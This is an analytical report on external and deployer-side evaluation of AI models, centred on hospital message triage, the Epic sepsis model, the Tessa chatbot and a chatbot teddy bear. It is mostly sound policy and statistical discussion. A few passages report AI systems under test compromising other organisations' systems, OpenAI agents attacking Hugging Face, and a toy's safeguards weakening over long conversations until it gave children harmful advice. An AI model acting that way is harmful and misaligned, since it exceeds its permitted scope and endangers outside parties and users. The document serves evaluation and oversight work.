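Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outsiders often tested the final version shortly before its public release. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. If a biologist finds a problem in the last week, the developer can do little except delay the release or add another filter.

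OpenAI signed longer agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised embedded evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, though OpenAI may still withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. Transluce will see only the models and documents that OpenAI has approved in advance. All four organisations specialise in testing AI, and it is unclear whether a team of physicians or virologists could get similar terms.

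Outsiders without an agreement have to wait for the release and open an account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, which reviews the policies of seven AI companies, notes that the companies can restrict these accounts and many block certain requests. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) mentions that many academics get free or subsidised use of developers' models. This lowers the cost of testing but doesn't give them access before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) observed that evaluations took place at the companies' discretion, which limited outsiders' access and made the quality of the evaluations uneven.

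### What the deployer gets

The deployer usually sees the model last, through the same commercial interface as any other customer. Charnock and colleagues' lowest category, no outside access before release, fits most deployers well. They note that in testing at that stage, safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of requests may leave the tester with too few answers for reliable statistics. A hospital group that wanted to run 2,000 old messages ten times each, to see whether the labels stayed the same, would need 20,000 requests.

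Developers sell fine-tuning to customers, so some deployers can change a model in ways that many outside testers cannot. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, has offered fine-tuning for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A hospital group could fine-tune such a model on its own messages and test the result before using it.

With the commercial interface, the hospital can count the emergencies that the system labels as routine, but it often can't explain the errors. A missed heart attack might come from the model, from a filter that cut part of the message, or from an update the developer made the week before. The hospital can try different instructions and see whether the error goes away, but finding the cause would require information that only the developer has.

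### Supplying the questions without running the model

Specialists who write questions for someone else to run, as SecureBio did, need no access to the model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask how much control such contributors have over an evaluation.

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power. Design authority is power over what to test and how. It covers setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score the answers, and supplying tasks, data or languages under rules that someone else has set. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing, data, funding and model access that the evaluation runs on. For each evaluation, they then ask on what terms the evaluators could use these resources, whether the evaluation was rigorous and suited its setting, and whether the evaluators could choose, run, publish and repeat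 it without anyone's approval.

#### Twelve African projects

They applied these questions to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents and settled their differences by discussion. When African teams designed the evaluation but others controlled the infrastructure, the teams' independence was never rated above "partial". Only two projects were rated "high", one on speech recognition at Sunbird AI in Uganda and one on the sentiment of tweets at South African universities. Both teams controlled their own resources, and Sunbird's study used only about 20 hours of high-end processor time.

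Computing power was not always the obstacle. In a study led from Barcelona, researchers in Spain tested an image model on fetal ultrasound scans collected by hospitals in five African countries. The work ran on a single consumer graphics card. The paper credits its ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images, but not with any part in the design or analysis.

In another project, Kenyan researchers argued that HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, neglects tropical diseases and relies on Western assumptions about clinical care. They proposed an alternative built on clinical guidelines. They needed no access to a model to make that argument, but they have not run the alternative.

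#### Three international exercises

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint testing exercises that an international network of ten government AI safety institutes held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

In the February exercise, Singapore's institute tested two models in ten languages, and Kenya's institute checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In July the network tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Australia, France and South Korea also contributed to the design without leading it, and all three ran their own tests. The reports record no model runs by Kenya in any exercise.

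The documents don't record Canada running any models either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. They don't show whether either country wanted to run models, and a report may leave out some of a participant's work. Secrecy can't explain the division in the February exercise, because anyone could download the two models that Singapore tested. Kenya may have lacked the computing power or staff, or the institutes may have agreed to split the work that way.

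The division matters when the scoring is wrong. In the July exercise, the automated scores differed from human reviewers' scores in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but could not change the scoring. Leading an exercise doesn't guarantee reliable scoring, however. In February the disagreement rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan had co-led that part of the exercise.

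Adan and colleagues conclude that supplying tasks and languages gives a participant a role in an evaluation but not control of it. As they acknowledge, this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistics. Even so, specialists who only write questions can't check how someone else ran them, follow up a strange answer, or repeat the test on the next version. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

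### Why developers limit access

NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* describes the main risks of such access. Outsiders could expose a developer's trade secrets or the controls that prevent misuse, and test data could reveal private facts about people. A company could also sue researchers for breaking its terms of service.

Access creates a risk of misuse because an evaluator who studies the classifiers that block questions about pathogens learns how to get past them, and leaked notes would help an attacker. An evaluator can also infer a model's size and design, even from word probabilities. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time, and 20 business days is most of a month in a release schedule.

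There are several replies to the security worries:

- Developers can build research interfaces that run a tester's white-box methods on the developer's own servers, so that the tester never holds a copy of the model. In one variant, the tester writes the code on a mock model and the developer runs it on the real one.
- Testers can work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.
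- Developers can bind testers with confidentiality agreements, as they do their staff. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees may be the bigger risk for leaked know-how, because developers regularly recruit from one another.
- Developers can match access to the stakes. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in capability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result. Accounts can expire automatically.

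These replies largely address concerns about trade secrets and security, although in 2024 Casper and colleagues still considered designing a secure and flexible research interface an open problem. They do less to address delay. An outside team could start on an earlier version of the model, but the model may change so much before release that the results no longer apply. The team could run the full test early and repeat part of it on the final version, if the developer gives it access soon enough.

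Wider access also carries risk. In 2026, misconfiguration let several evaluations that developers ran with outside partners reach real systems. Secrecy is a problem too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that models under test compromised other organisations' systems, and Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified this.

### When access does not produce evidence

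Access does not guarantee useful findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the developers' new commitments produce them. An inquiry into an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 shows part of the difficulty, though it was not a pre-release test. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One researcher said the agents' output was often wrong or left out key details.

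A virology test could run into the same problem. If the tester asks each of 100 questions 20 times on three versions of a model, the virologists have 6,000 answers to grade. They may have to leave most of the grading to an automated judge and check only a sample.

Results from even a well-graded test may not carry over to real use. Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Casper and colleagues ask that auditors at least disclose their access and methods. For the virus questions, that means stating which version the tester used, which safeguards were on, whether the tester fine-tuned the model and how many days the work took.

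## Integration: what the deployer knows that a test of the model alone misses

A hospital group that connects a model to its patients' messages decides what the model sees and what happens to its answers. Someone who has tested only the model knows neither of these things, even with white-box access and a team of physicians.

### What a deployer adds to a model

Take the patient who writes in the evening that she has indigestion and an aching jaw. Whether she gets help in time depends partly on the model and partly on six things around it. Each can create a harm or remove one:

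- The hospital's instructions tell the model what counts as urgent. A manager who worries about overloading the nurses might write "choose urgent only when you are sure", and the model might then label her message routine. "If in doubt, choose urgent" could send it to a nurse.
- Documents and records supply facts that the patient leaves out. A history of heart disease makes jaw pain more alarming. An old triage protocol that mentions only chest pain could lead the model to dismiss it.
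- Tools let the model act. If it can page the nurse on duty, the patient may get a call within minutes. If it can send replies, it may tell her to expect an answer the next working day, and she may wait at home when she would otherwise have phoned.
- Patients differ from one hospital to another in how they write, which languages they use and how ill they are. A model that does well on tidy test messages may miss an emergency described in slang.
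- Staff can catch the model's errors. A nurse who skims the routine messages at ten in the evening may notice the jaw pain. After seeing the model get hundreds of messages right, she may also stop looking.
- The system will sometimes fail. If the connection to the developer's servers drops on a Saturday, unlabelled messages could go to a nurse, or they could sit in the routine queue until Monday.

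Even if a model is equally accurate at two clinics, its urgent labels will be less reliable at the one where emergencies are rarer. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of emergencies and 90% of harmless messages at both. At the first clinic, 8% of messages are emergencies, close to the share that Basu and colleagues found among Medicaid patients. Out of 1,000 messages, the model marks 72 of the 80 emergencies as urgent, along with 92 harmless messages, so 44% of the urgent labels are right. At the second clinic, only 1% of messages are emergencies. Out of 1,000 messages, the model marks 9 of the 10 emergencies as urgent, along with 99 harmless messages, so only 8% of the urgent labels are right. Nurses there would open about twelve messages marked urgent for each emergency, and might begin to skim them.

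Staffing can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a model misses 10 of every 100 emergencies. If a nurse rereads the messages marked routine each evening and catches 8 of those 10, two patients wait until morning. At a hospital where nobody rereads them, all ten wait. If the first hospital switched to a model that missed 20 and the nurse caught the same proportion, only four patients would wait. Someone who tested only the models would see that the second hospital now has the better one and wrongly conclude that fewer of its patients wait.

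### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already seen results fail to carry over with an older kind of AI. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model to predict sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. The model was a statistical formula that turned data in the patient's record into a risk score, and Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

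*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study included 27,697 adult patients who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes.

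The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

Wong and colleagues found that the model, set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had also recognised many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the patients it identified, 7% of all those with sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert was most likely to help these patients.

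The gap reflects a change in the definition of sepsis as well as a change of hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. The comparison can't separate the effects of the new patients and the new definition. But the definition matters when a hospital uses the tool, because an alert that arrives after the doctor has acted is of little use.

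The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. The first version counted antibiotics among its inputs, so its scores probably reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. A tester with only a table of scores and diagnoses could easily miss this, but someone who knew when doctors on the ward order antibiotics would have reason to look for it.

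A comparison of nine hospitals that all used the same model gives cleaner evidence that the setting matters. It covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other illness in very sick patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across all outside checks of the first version.

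Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. It beat the first version at every site. Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the outside results were in the same region, but they varied widely:

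| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Patients flagged at that score who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital has to choose the score that triggers an alert, and the table shows why it can't copy another hospital's choice. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. Laboratory speed also mattered. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan met the criteria in that hour with no count available, compared with about 10% at Emory. Wong and colleagues conclude that each health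 system should validate the model locally.

### Does this apply to language models?

The sepsis model learned from hospital records and produced a single number. A language model learns from a wide range of text, so it may depend less on the habits of particular hospitals. But a hospital still has to decide when the system should alert someone, and its patients and staff differ from those elsewhere.

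A few language-model systems have now been tested where they are used. The review *Transforming sepsis management* describes COMPOSER-LLM, which predicts sepsis by combining ordinary record data with predictors from a language model. In a prospective pilot, which followed patients during their care, it caught 68% to 72% of sepsis cases, and 32% to 36% of its alerts were right. The alert figure looks better than any in the table above, but different patients and definitions could explain that. The review calls it an early pilot of limited scale and says the language model's robustness is unproven. The pilot's own hospital can use these results to estimate roughly how many false alarms to expect, but they may not hold at another hospital.

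### Why a finding should not transfer automatically

This evidence fits the rule from Kalkar and colleagues that a finding holds only within stated limits and should not carry over automatically, even to a new workflow, customer base or jurisdiction. They also want each evaluation record to state who operates the system, whom it may affect, which decisions people still make, what data and tools influence the result, and what the evaluators left out.

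Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, draw a similar conclusion from self-driving cars. Companies that tested such cars in California reported their mileage and their "disengagements", when the automated driving stopped and a person took over. These reports can't be used to rank the companies, because each chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions. Even an analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which compared their crashes with benchmarks for human drivers, supports a conclusion only about similar places, roads and conditions. Lin and colleagues treat the domain of use as part of the claim, so a claim that a car is safe is incomplete unless it says where.

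Applied strictly, the rule would require a full study at every hospital, which would be expensive. Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using its second model by August 2025. But the word "automatically" leaves room to argue that two settings are alike. A community hospital whose patients resemble those at another could reasonably start from that hospital's results and check a smaller sample of its own. A cancer centre couldn't rely on a community hospital's results in this way, because the nine-hospital study found that the earlier model performed worse on patients like its own. Judging whether two settings are alike requires knowing which of their features matter, and that knowledge comes from tests in several places.

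### Two products that went wrong in use

#### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, a US non-profit, offered to people worried about their eating. Psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis and Stanford had designed it to send prewritten messages. They had tested that version in a randomised trial with about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, and it reduced the women's concerns about weight and shape. Cass, a company that runs mental health chatbots, hosted it.

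In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot Tessa and published its answers. It had recommended counting calories and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer a day. A psychologist who tried it got similar advice, and the association took Tessa offline. In June, NPR reported that Cass had added a generative AI feature the year before. Cass said its contract allowed the change, while the association said nobody had told it.

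The trial was sound evidence about an earlier version of Tessa, but the software had since changed. The new advice would also pass many general tests, because a doctor might give it to an overweight patient with no history of disordered eating, but it was dangerous for the people who used Tessa. The psychologists knew this and had designed for it, but the company that changed the software apparently didn't bring them back to test the new version.

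#### AI toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested toys with built-in chatbots for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One was Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told testers where to find knives and matches in a home and how to light a match, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy withdrew the bear for a safety review and later put it back on sale.

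OpenAI had tested GPT-4o as a general-purpose model before release, and ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13. An adult who asks how to light a match should get an answer, but FoloToy put the model in a teddy bear, where a child could get the same answer. FoloToy's staff could have found the problem without access to the model's internals by talking to the bear for an hour as a curious child might. A test of single questions might still have missed the worst responses, because the safeguards weakened as the conversations went on.

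In both cases an outsider found the fault after launch, using only the access any customer had. These cases don't show how often deployers miss such faults, because the ones they fix before launch rarely make the news.

### The case for judging safety in context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They think that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningful only in a specified context. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may just tell the recipient about a deadline and ask them to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too.

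They conclude from this that most defences against misuse should sit outside the model, such as scanners that catch phishing emails whoever wrote them. Testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour should aim to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than ask whether a model can be misused, since the answer is always yes. They also think third parties should lead this work, because a developer that built the most powerful attack it could might find a danger it cannot remove, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

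The essay is mostly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to many other failures, and they grant that studying models makes sense where people rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice. An example is counting how often a model invents court cases.

In comments to the US government, the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a US think tank, argues that regulators should focus on operators, its word for deployers, because operators make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects society. An operator would have to show that it had controls to verify that the system works as intended and to find and correct harmful outcomes. Regulators would base penalties on the harm and on whether the operator had been negligent or meant to cause harm. According to The Next Platform's *Making AI Users Accountable For Their Algorithms*, Joshua New, who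 co-wrote the think tank's earlier report on the subject, expected developers to face market pressure to provide the necessary controls, since operators would stop buying systems without them.

The think tank gives the example of Boston's public schools, which in 2018 used an algorithm from MIT researchers to plan bus routes and school hours. It cut 50 of 650 buses and $5 million in costs, and spread the most convenient start times equally across racial groups. Parents still objected so strongly that the district dropped it. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and some families would have had to manage several timetables. The algorithm met the goals the district had set, but a test with a few hundred families might have shown that those goals were wrong.

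The same comments raise a problem with leaving testing to deployers. More than 700 companies use one vendor's tools to screen job applications. Research that the think tank cites suggests that when many employers rely on the same ranking, they can make more errors overall than if each used a different and slightly worse one. Every employer could test the tool carefully in its own setting, find that it works, and miss this problem. Detecting it requires someone who can examine results across many deployers, such as the vendor or a public body.

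### Where no careful deployer stands in between

The main reply is that some people choose the context themselves. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will use a general chatbot under a false pretext, or download a model and fine-tune it on their own computer, rather than go through a hospital's triage system with its instructions and nurses. An attacker who runs their own copy is the deployer, so no legitimate deployer's test covers that use.

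The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, argued in a comment that NTIA quotes that it is "insufficient" to test a system for dangerous behaviour only under the terms of its intended deployment. It said testers should attack the system with everything an attacker could get, including fine-tuning and other widely available tools. This is a model-level test, and testers have to assume the worst plausible context because nobody can know the real one.

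Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are obtaining materials, culturing cells without killing them, and spreading the result. They added that a model that refused every question useful for those steps would have to refuse most of synthetic biology. Their point about refusals still holds, but their point about the hard parts has weakened, because keeping cells alive is partly a matter of troubleshooting, and models now outscore most virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Measuring how much this adds to an attacker's chances requires uplift studies, which hospitals and law firms will not run.

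Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful however it is used. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. That seems right for testing too. Checking how the hospital's product handles the patient's jaw pain requires testing the product itself, while checking whether a model can help with a pathogen requires testing the model at its most capable and with the fewest safeguards.

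Products like Kumma fall in between. OpenAI couldn't know that someone would put GPT-4o into that bear, but it could guess that somebody would sell the model to children. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that developers of general-purpose systems invent plausible uses, starting with the riskiest, and test the system in each by following the steps a user would take. They add that this can't replace a test of the real use. The acceptable score may also differ between uses, since a rate of factual errors that ruins a news service might not matter in a tool for writing fiction.

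### Getting the deployer's knowledge into a test

Much of what a deployer knows isn't written down. A nurse knows that nobody looks at the routine queue during the shift change at seven, but a tester from outside wouldn't think to ask about it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for collecting this kind of knowledge before anyone chooses a test.

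The team first establishes who is involved, what the system is for, what limits people work under and which rules apply. It then interviews the people who will make decisions about the system, use it, be accountable for it or be affected by it. A language model can help by summarising policies and logs, but Holmes and colleagues think that informal workarounds and time pressure usually come out only in conversation. The team groups the concerns and turns each into a "construct", a defined, observable property or outcome. Finally, it writes down how the system might cause that outcome and what evidence would show it.

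The resulting document, called a Context Brief, also records what remains uncertain, which questions testers can answer from the model's output alone, and which require watching the system in use.

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method with a publicly owned railway of 1,000 employees that wants to use AI to rank applicants for safety-critical control-room jobs. Managers ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether staff will rely on it too much, whether it shifts liability to frontline workers, and who gains or loses from it. The tool may affect hiring less through its scores than through the order it shows applications in, because hurried screeners may read the first few carefully and barely look at the rest. Testing the ranking model alone wouldn't reveal this effect.

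The hospital could fill in part of a brief like this:

| What staff or patients ask | Construct | What to measure | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it understand how our patients write? | Recognition of emergencies in everyday language | Share of past emergencies described in slang that the system labels urgent | On old messages |
| Will anyone notice a mistake overnight? | Delay after a missed emergency | Time until a person reads a message that the system wrongly labelled routine | In use, during a supervised trial |
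| Will nurses stop trusting the urgent label? | Alert fatigue | Time nurses take to open urgent messages in the first week and the eighth | In use |

A third party or the developer could run the first of these tests if the hospital could share the messages. The other two need the hospital's own staff and shifts. A trial of this kind also needs a safeguard, such as a nurse who keeps reading every message until the results are in.

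The railway example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it finds faults an ordinary test would miss. Schwartz also co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, so the two proposals don't independently support each other. The procedure takes time from people who are already busy, and deployers may lack the staff and data to follow it. Even so, Tessa suggests what a short version might achieve. If someone had asked an eating disorder clinician what the chatbot must never say, the clinician would probably have said "diet advice" within minutes. Someone would then have had to test whether the chatbot gave diet advice, and repeat the test each time Cass changed the software.

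## Whether deployers are able to test

A hospital that knows when nobody reads its routine message queue may still be unable to test a model. Testing also requires physicians with time to label old messages, someone who can run the model on them, and someone who can interpret the score. Holmes and colleagues observe that many organisations adopting AI have no dedicated evaluation capability. They use whatever assessment tools are available, which rarely measure what they most want to know.

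*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that even academic medical centres vary in how they evaluate AI. Its interviews found that some had well-defined arrangements, some had emerging ones, and some had "interpersonal" ones, depending on their resources.

### What US hospitals report

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association, which sends an information technology survey to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the subject complete it. Several questions cover predictive AI, which includes models that estimate a patient's risk, such as Epic's sepsis score.

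In a 2025 Health Affairs paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey answers from more than 2,400 hospitals. They found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, such as more false alarms for one group of patients than another.

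The latest federal figures are somewhat better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) draws on answers from 2,080 hospitals, of which 1,587 used predictive AI. Among the hospitals using it, 71% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. The report's higher figures, 82% and 74%, also count hospitals that had checked only some or a few of their models. Another 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias, although they were supposed to be the best-informed people at their hospitals.

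Hospitals vary widely around these averages. The table gives the share of AI-using hospitals in 2024 that made each check on all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other hospital.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
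| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Uses the market-leading record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses other record software | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and system members grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. About three-quarters of that growth came from system members improving. The figure for independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%, but only 37% of them used predictive AI, so the drop is based on few hospitals and may be due to chance.

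In Nong's study, hospitals with higher profit margins and hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients. Those hospitals probably have the most to learn from a local test, because they had no part in building the model.

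These numbers may well overstate how much hospitals test. Hospitals reported what share of models someone had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", so one member of a large system could answer based on a test at another. They weren't asked whether the test came before launch, how many patients it covered or what the hospital did with the result. About half the hospitals never replied. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for differences in size, ownership and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't reply because they don't test.

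*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but defined users more broadly, which gave a sample of 1,752 hospitals. Of these, 32.6% did none of the three checks for most or all of their predictive models. Among that group, 28% already had generative AI, meaning language models and similar tools, built into their record systems.

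Generative AI has spread quickly since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used it in 2025. Counting only tools built into the record system, use roughly doubled in a year, from about 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. By then, 42% of hospitals used AI to draft messages to patients and 32% had a chatbot for patients.

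Richwine and colleagues describe adoption and suppliers, not testing. In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked hospitals what share of their generative tools they had evaluated on their own data. It repeated the question in its next survey (American Hospital Association, 2026) and added agents that complete tasks by themselves to the list of AI in use. For now, the figures for predictive AI are the nearest guide. They may overstate how much hospitals can test generative tools, because a hospital can compare a sepsis score with a diagnosis, whereas somebody has to read a drafted message to judge it.

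### What a small local test can show

Suppose a hospital does test its triage system by running 300 old messages through it, and physicians find no errors in the labels. The failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The reasoning takes a few lines. Call the true failure rate p. If the cases are independent, the chance that one message goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with a clean test is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

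(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 messages without a failure, p could still be 3/300, or 1%, and a hospital that then handled 10,000 messages could have 100 failures.

The cases must be independent for this to hold. Ten rewordings of each of 30 messages don't count as 300 independent cases, and neither do ten messages from each of 30 patients. The harm must also be possible in every case, because a model can't miss an emergency in a harmless message. At the 8.2% rate that Basu and colleagues found among Medicaid patients, 300 messages contain about 25 emergencies. A model that catches all 25 could still be missing about 11% of emergencies overall.

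To collect 300 emergencies at that rate, the hospital's physicians would need to read more than 3,600 messages. If three physicians each spent a minute on every message, they would spend more than 180 hours in total. A clinic where only 1% of messages are emergencies would need 30,000 messages. The hospital could save time by starting with patients who later went to its emergency department, but it would miss those who went to a different hospital or died at home.

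A small test is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If the system misses 10% of emergencies, a test with 30 emergencies has a 96% chance of catching at least one miss. A badly worded instruction or an outdated triage protocol in the system's reference documents could easily cause that many misses, and these are the faults that a developer can't see. So a hospital that can afford only a modest test should still run one, provided nobody takes a clean result as proof that rare failures don't happen.

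Hospitals can pool their results to test for rare failures. If twenty hospitals each run 300 relevant cases on the same version of a model and find no failures in the combined 6,000, their average failure rate is probably no higher than 0.05%. One hospital could still be much worse than the rest. If nineteen had a failure rate of zero and the twentieth had a rate of 1%, the average would be 0.05%, and the twentieth would have about a one in twenty chance of finding no failures in its own 300 cases. Pooling therefore suits harms that come from the model itself and would occur at any hospital.

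The developer is also well placed to test for rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. Few hospitals could collect that many, but a developer could run the test once for all its customers. A developer can also search for a rare failure instead of waiting for one to appear in a sample. Its physicians might write 500 messages in which a heart attack looks like something else, whereas a single hospital receives only a few such messages a year. The hospital couldn't use the model's score on these messages to estimate how often it would miss a heart attack, because they don't resemble the messages the hospital usually receives, but the score would show whether the weakness exists.

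Neither the developer's large test nor the hospital's small one is likely to find harms that are both rare and specific to one place, such as an emergency described in a local expression during a shift change. The hospital would have to watch for them after launch, but only 58% of the hospitals using AI in the 2024 federal figures monitored all or most of their models.

### Updates, contracts and the wish to launch

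Most hospitals that use generative AI depend on tools built by others. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025, 85% of these hospitals had tools from outside developers and 61% had tools from the company that supplies their record system. Only 29% had developed any themselves, and the researchers think this mostly meant adapting a commercial model, for instance by writing instructions for it.

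A supplier can therefore change the model after the hospital has tested it, and the clean result on 300 messages then applies only to the old version. Repeating the test needn't be expensive, since the physicians' labels are the costly part and the hospital can keep them. But someone has to tell the hospital about the change. The association that offered Tessa said nobody had told it when Tessa was changed. The hospital also needs new messages if staff keep adjusting the instructions until the same 300 come out right, because they have then fitted the system to those messages and can't tell from them how it does on the rest.

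A contract could require the supplier to announce updates in advance and to keep the old version running while the hospital repeats its test. A large hospital group might get such terms, but a 20-bed hospital would probably have to accept the standard contract.

Contracts can also hinder testing. If the terms forbid a customer to probe the software for weaknesses or share the results, the hospital can't bring in an outside tester or pool its findings with other hospitals. An outside tester may also need patient records, which can be hard to get. The American Hospital Association's 2025 questionnaire asks hospitals how often they have encountered various ways a record-system vendor might hold back data, such as high fees, technical barriers, and contract or intellectual property terms that discourage connections with third parties. The questions are about data exchange in general, but a tester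 who needed several thousand old messages from the record system could face the same barriers.

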